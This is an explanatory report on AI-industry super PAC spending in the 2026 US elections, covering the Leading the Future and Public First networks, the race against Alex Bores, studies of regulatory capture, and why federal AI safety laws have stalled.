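In August 2025, weeks after the moratorium failed, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* describes a network with one arm for Democrats, one for Republicans, one added later for supporters of data centres, and a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Most of the disclosed money came from the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. The network wants a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws.

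Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who has also been ARI's president, heads its nonprofit arm. Anthropic gave that arm $20 million on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The safety side therefore also relied on an AI company's money, and it could match the industry's spending partly because the industry had split.

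The two networks are closer on policy than their advertising suggests. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) found that both accept some rules, including protections for children. Leading the Future supported the final version of New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul had weakened, while attacking Alex Bores for having wanted the stronger version.

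### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act as a state legislator, ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in June 2026. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Safety-minded groups spent $19 million supporting him, most of it from Public First (Rogelberg 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*). He lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote.

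Neither side could show that it had decided the race. Bores lost despite having more than twice as much AI money behind him as against him, but Lasher was the favourite, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had put $10 million into helping him. According to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), the industry groups had made AI a more visible issue for voters, which may have helped the candidates they opposed. Leading the Future saw its target lose to a candidate who promised to regulate AI in much the same way, without taking cues from either company.

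Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, a legislator in another state who saw $8 million spent against Bores might decide not to introduce her own bill, and that influence would be almost impossible to see. However, there is little sign that legislators in general have been intimidated. Carson told CNBC he had seen more AI bills introduced, and in November, 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, founded a caucus on AI safety (Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

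### Whether the money won seats

By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had supported had won their primaries. This says little about the money, because a super PAC can raise its success rate by choosing safe candidates. The writer Molly White explains the trick with the crypto network Fairshake, on which Leading the Future modelled itself (White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, and 10 of the 18 that were competitive:

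(74 + 10) ÷ (74 + 18) = 84 ÷ 92 ≈ 91%

The rate in competitive races was only 56%. Sledge found that by late October just 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

The AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats across the whole election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The table includes the South Carolina race and others from *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

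| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | About $5m from Leading the Future for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | Marques lost in November |
| Maine, Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

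Most Republicans that either side backed in close races lost, but many would have lost anyway, because Democrats won both chambers that night. For the same reason, Public First can't claim credit for Evans's defeat. In South Carolina the money may have hurt Graham, since her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and voters elsewhere rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. A month earlier, OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

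Companies can lose races and still get the laws they want from Congress. CNBC notes that after Fairshake's spending in 2024, Congress passed a law the crypto industry wanted on stablecoins, a kind of digital currency. Trump wanted the law too, so the spending may have made little difference. AI companies can also approach the president directly. Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* suggests that super PACs and gifts to projects such as Trump's ballroom may achieve more than ordinary lobbying while the White House makes most AI policy. The calls that stopped the signing in May 2026 did not require super PAC spending or gifts.

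### Studies of corporate capture

Scholars use the term "regulatory capture" for an industry bending public rules to its own benefit. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, sets two conditions for capture. The policy must go against the public interest, and industry influence must be the cause. A rule that a company proposed is therefore not capture if it serves the public interest.

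Researchers interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in early 2024, excluding anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. Interviewees mentioned agenda-setting, or steering which problems officials consider, in 15 sessions and direct advocacy in 13. In 10, they mentioned academic capture, in which companies influence the researchers whom officials consult. This applies to outside research groups too, because a think tank that depends on company money can pass on a company's view to officials who believe it is independent.

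Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about the licences that critics of the safety groups feared would protect large companies. These were opinions from a small sample, and the lead author was a fellow at RAND, which had its own proposals for regulation. The interviews show which channels of influence informed people suspected, but not how often each one worked.

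The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a 2026 study that looked for signs of regulatory capture in news coverage. Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities read 100 stories published around the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that matched 27 established patterns of capture. The most common included attempts to shape the narrative officials heard, usually by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and disputed interpretations of competition, privacy, copyright and labour law.

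The researchers say they cannot establish that these efforts caused the public to lose influence. Counting cases in the news finds arguments made in public but misses private calls. The companies' most common argument, that rules slow innovation, may sometimes be true, and a minister who accepts it has not necessarily been captured by industry. The same method would probably find many attempts by campaigners to frame the debate too. The study documents how companies argue, which is useful to a legislator who hears the same phrase from several sources, but it can't show which decisions the companies changed.

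### Why a majority has few federal rules

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties. Yet Congress has passed no binding law on the safety of frontier models. Company money probably explains part of this, but the election results suggest it isn't the main reason.

Many people hold this opinion but don't base their vote on it. Blue Rose Research, a polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, and AI ranked 29th, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue (Rogelberg). A member of Congress can disappoint two-thirds of her voters on AI and still win if they vote on prices and health care. People who say AI is moving too fast also have different worries, including jobs, children, electricity bills and extinction, and might not support the same bill. When voters could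 decide on a specific local data centre proposal themselves, they nearly always rejected it.

American institutions also make it easier to stop a law than to pass one. Blackburn and her allies needed a simple majority to delete a provision, and opponents could vote for deletion for different reasons. A safety bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, agreement on each clause, and the president's signature. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) reports that Trump called in September for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Democrats will control Congress from January, but they can't override a veto without many Republican votes.

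State AI laws complicate any compromise. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told CNBC that overriding them would be the foundation of whatever Republicans passed, and companies have little reason to accept strict federal rules without an override. Carson told CNBC in July that he could accept one in return for a comprehensive federal law. But the September letter to the Senate, which ARI signed, asked Congress to let states keep adding their own rules.
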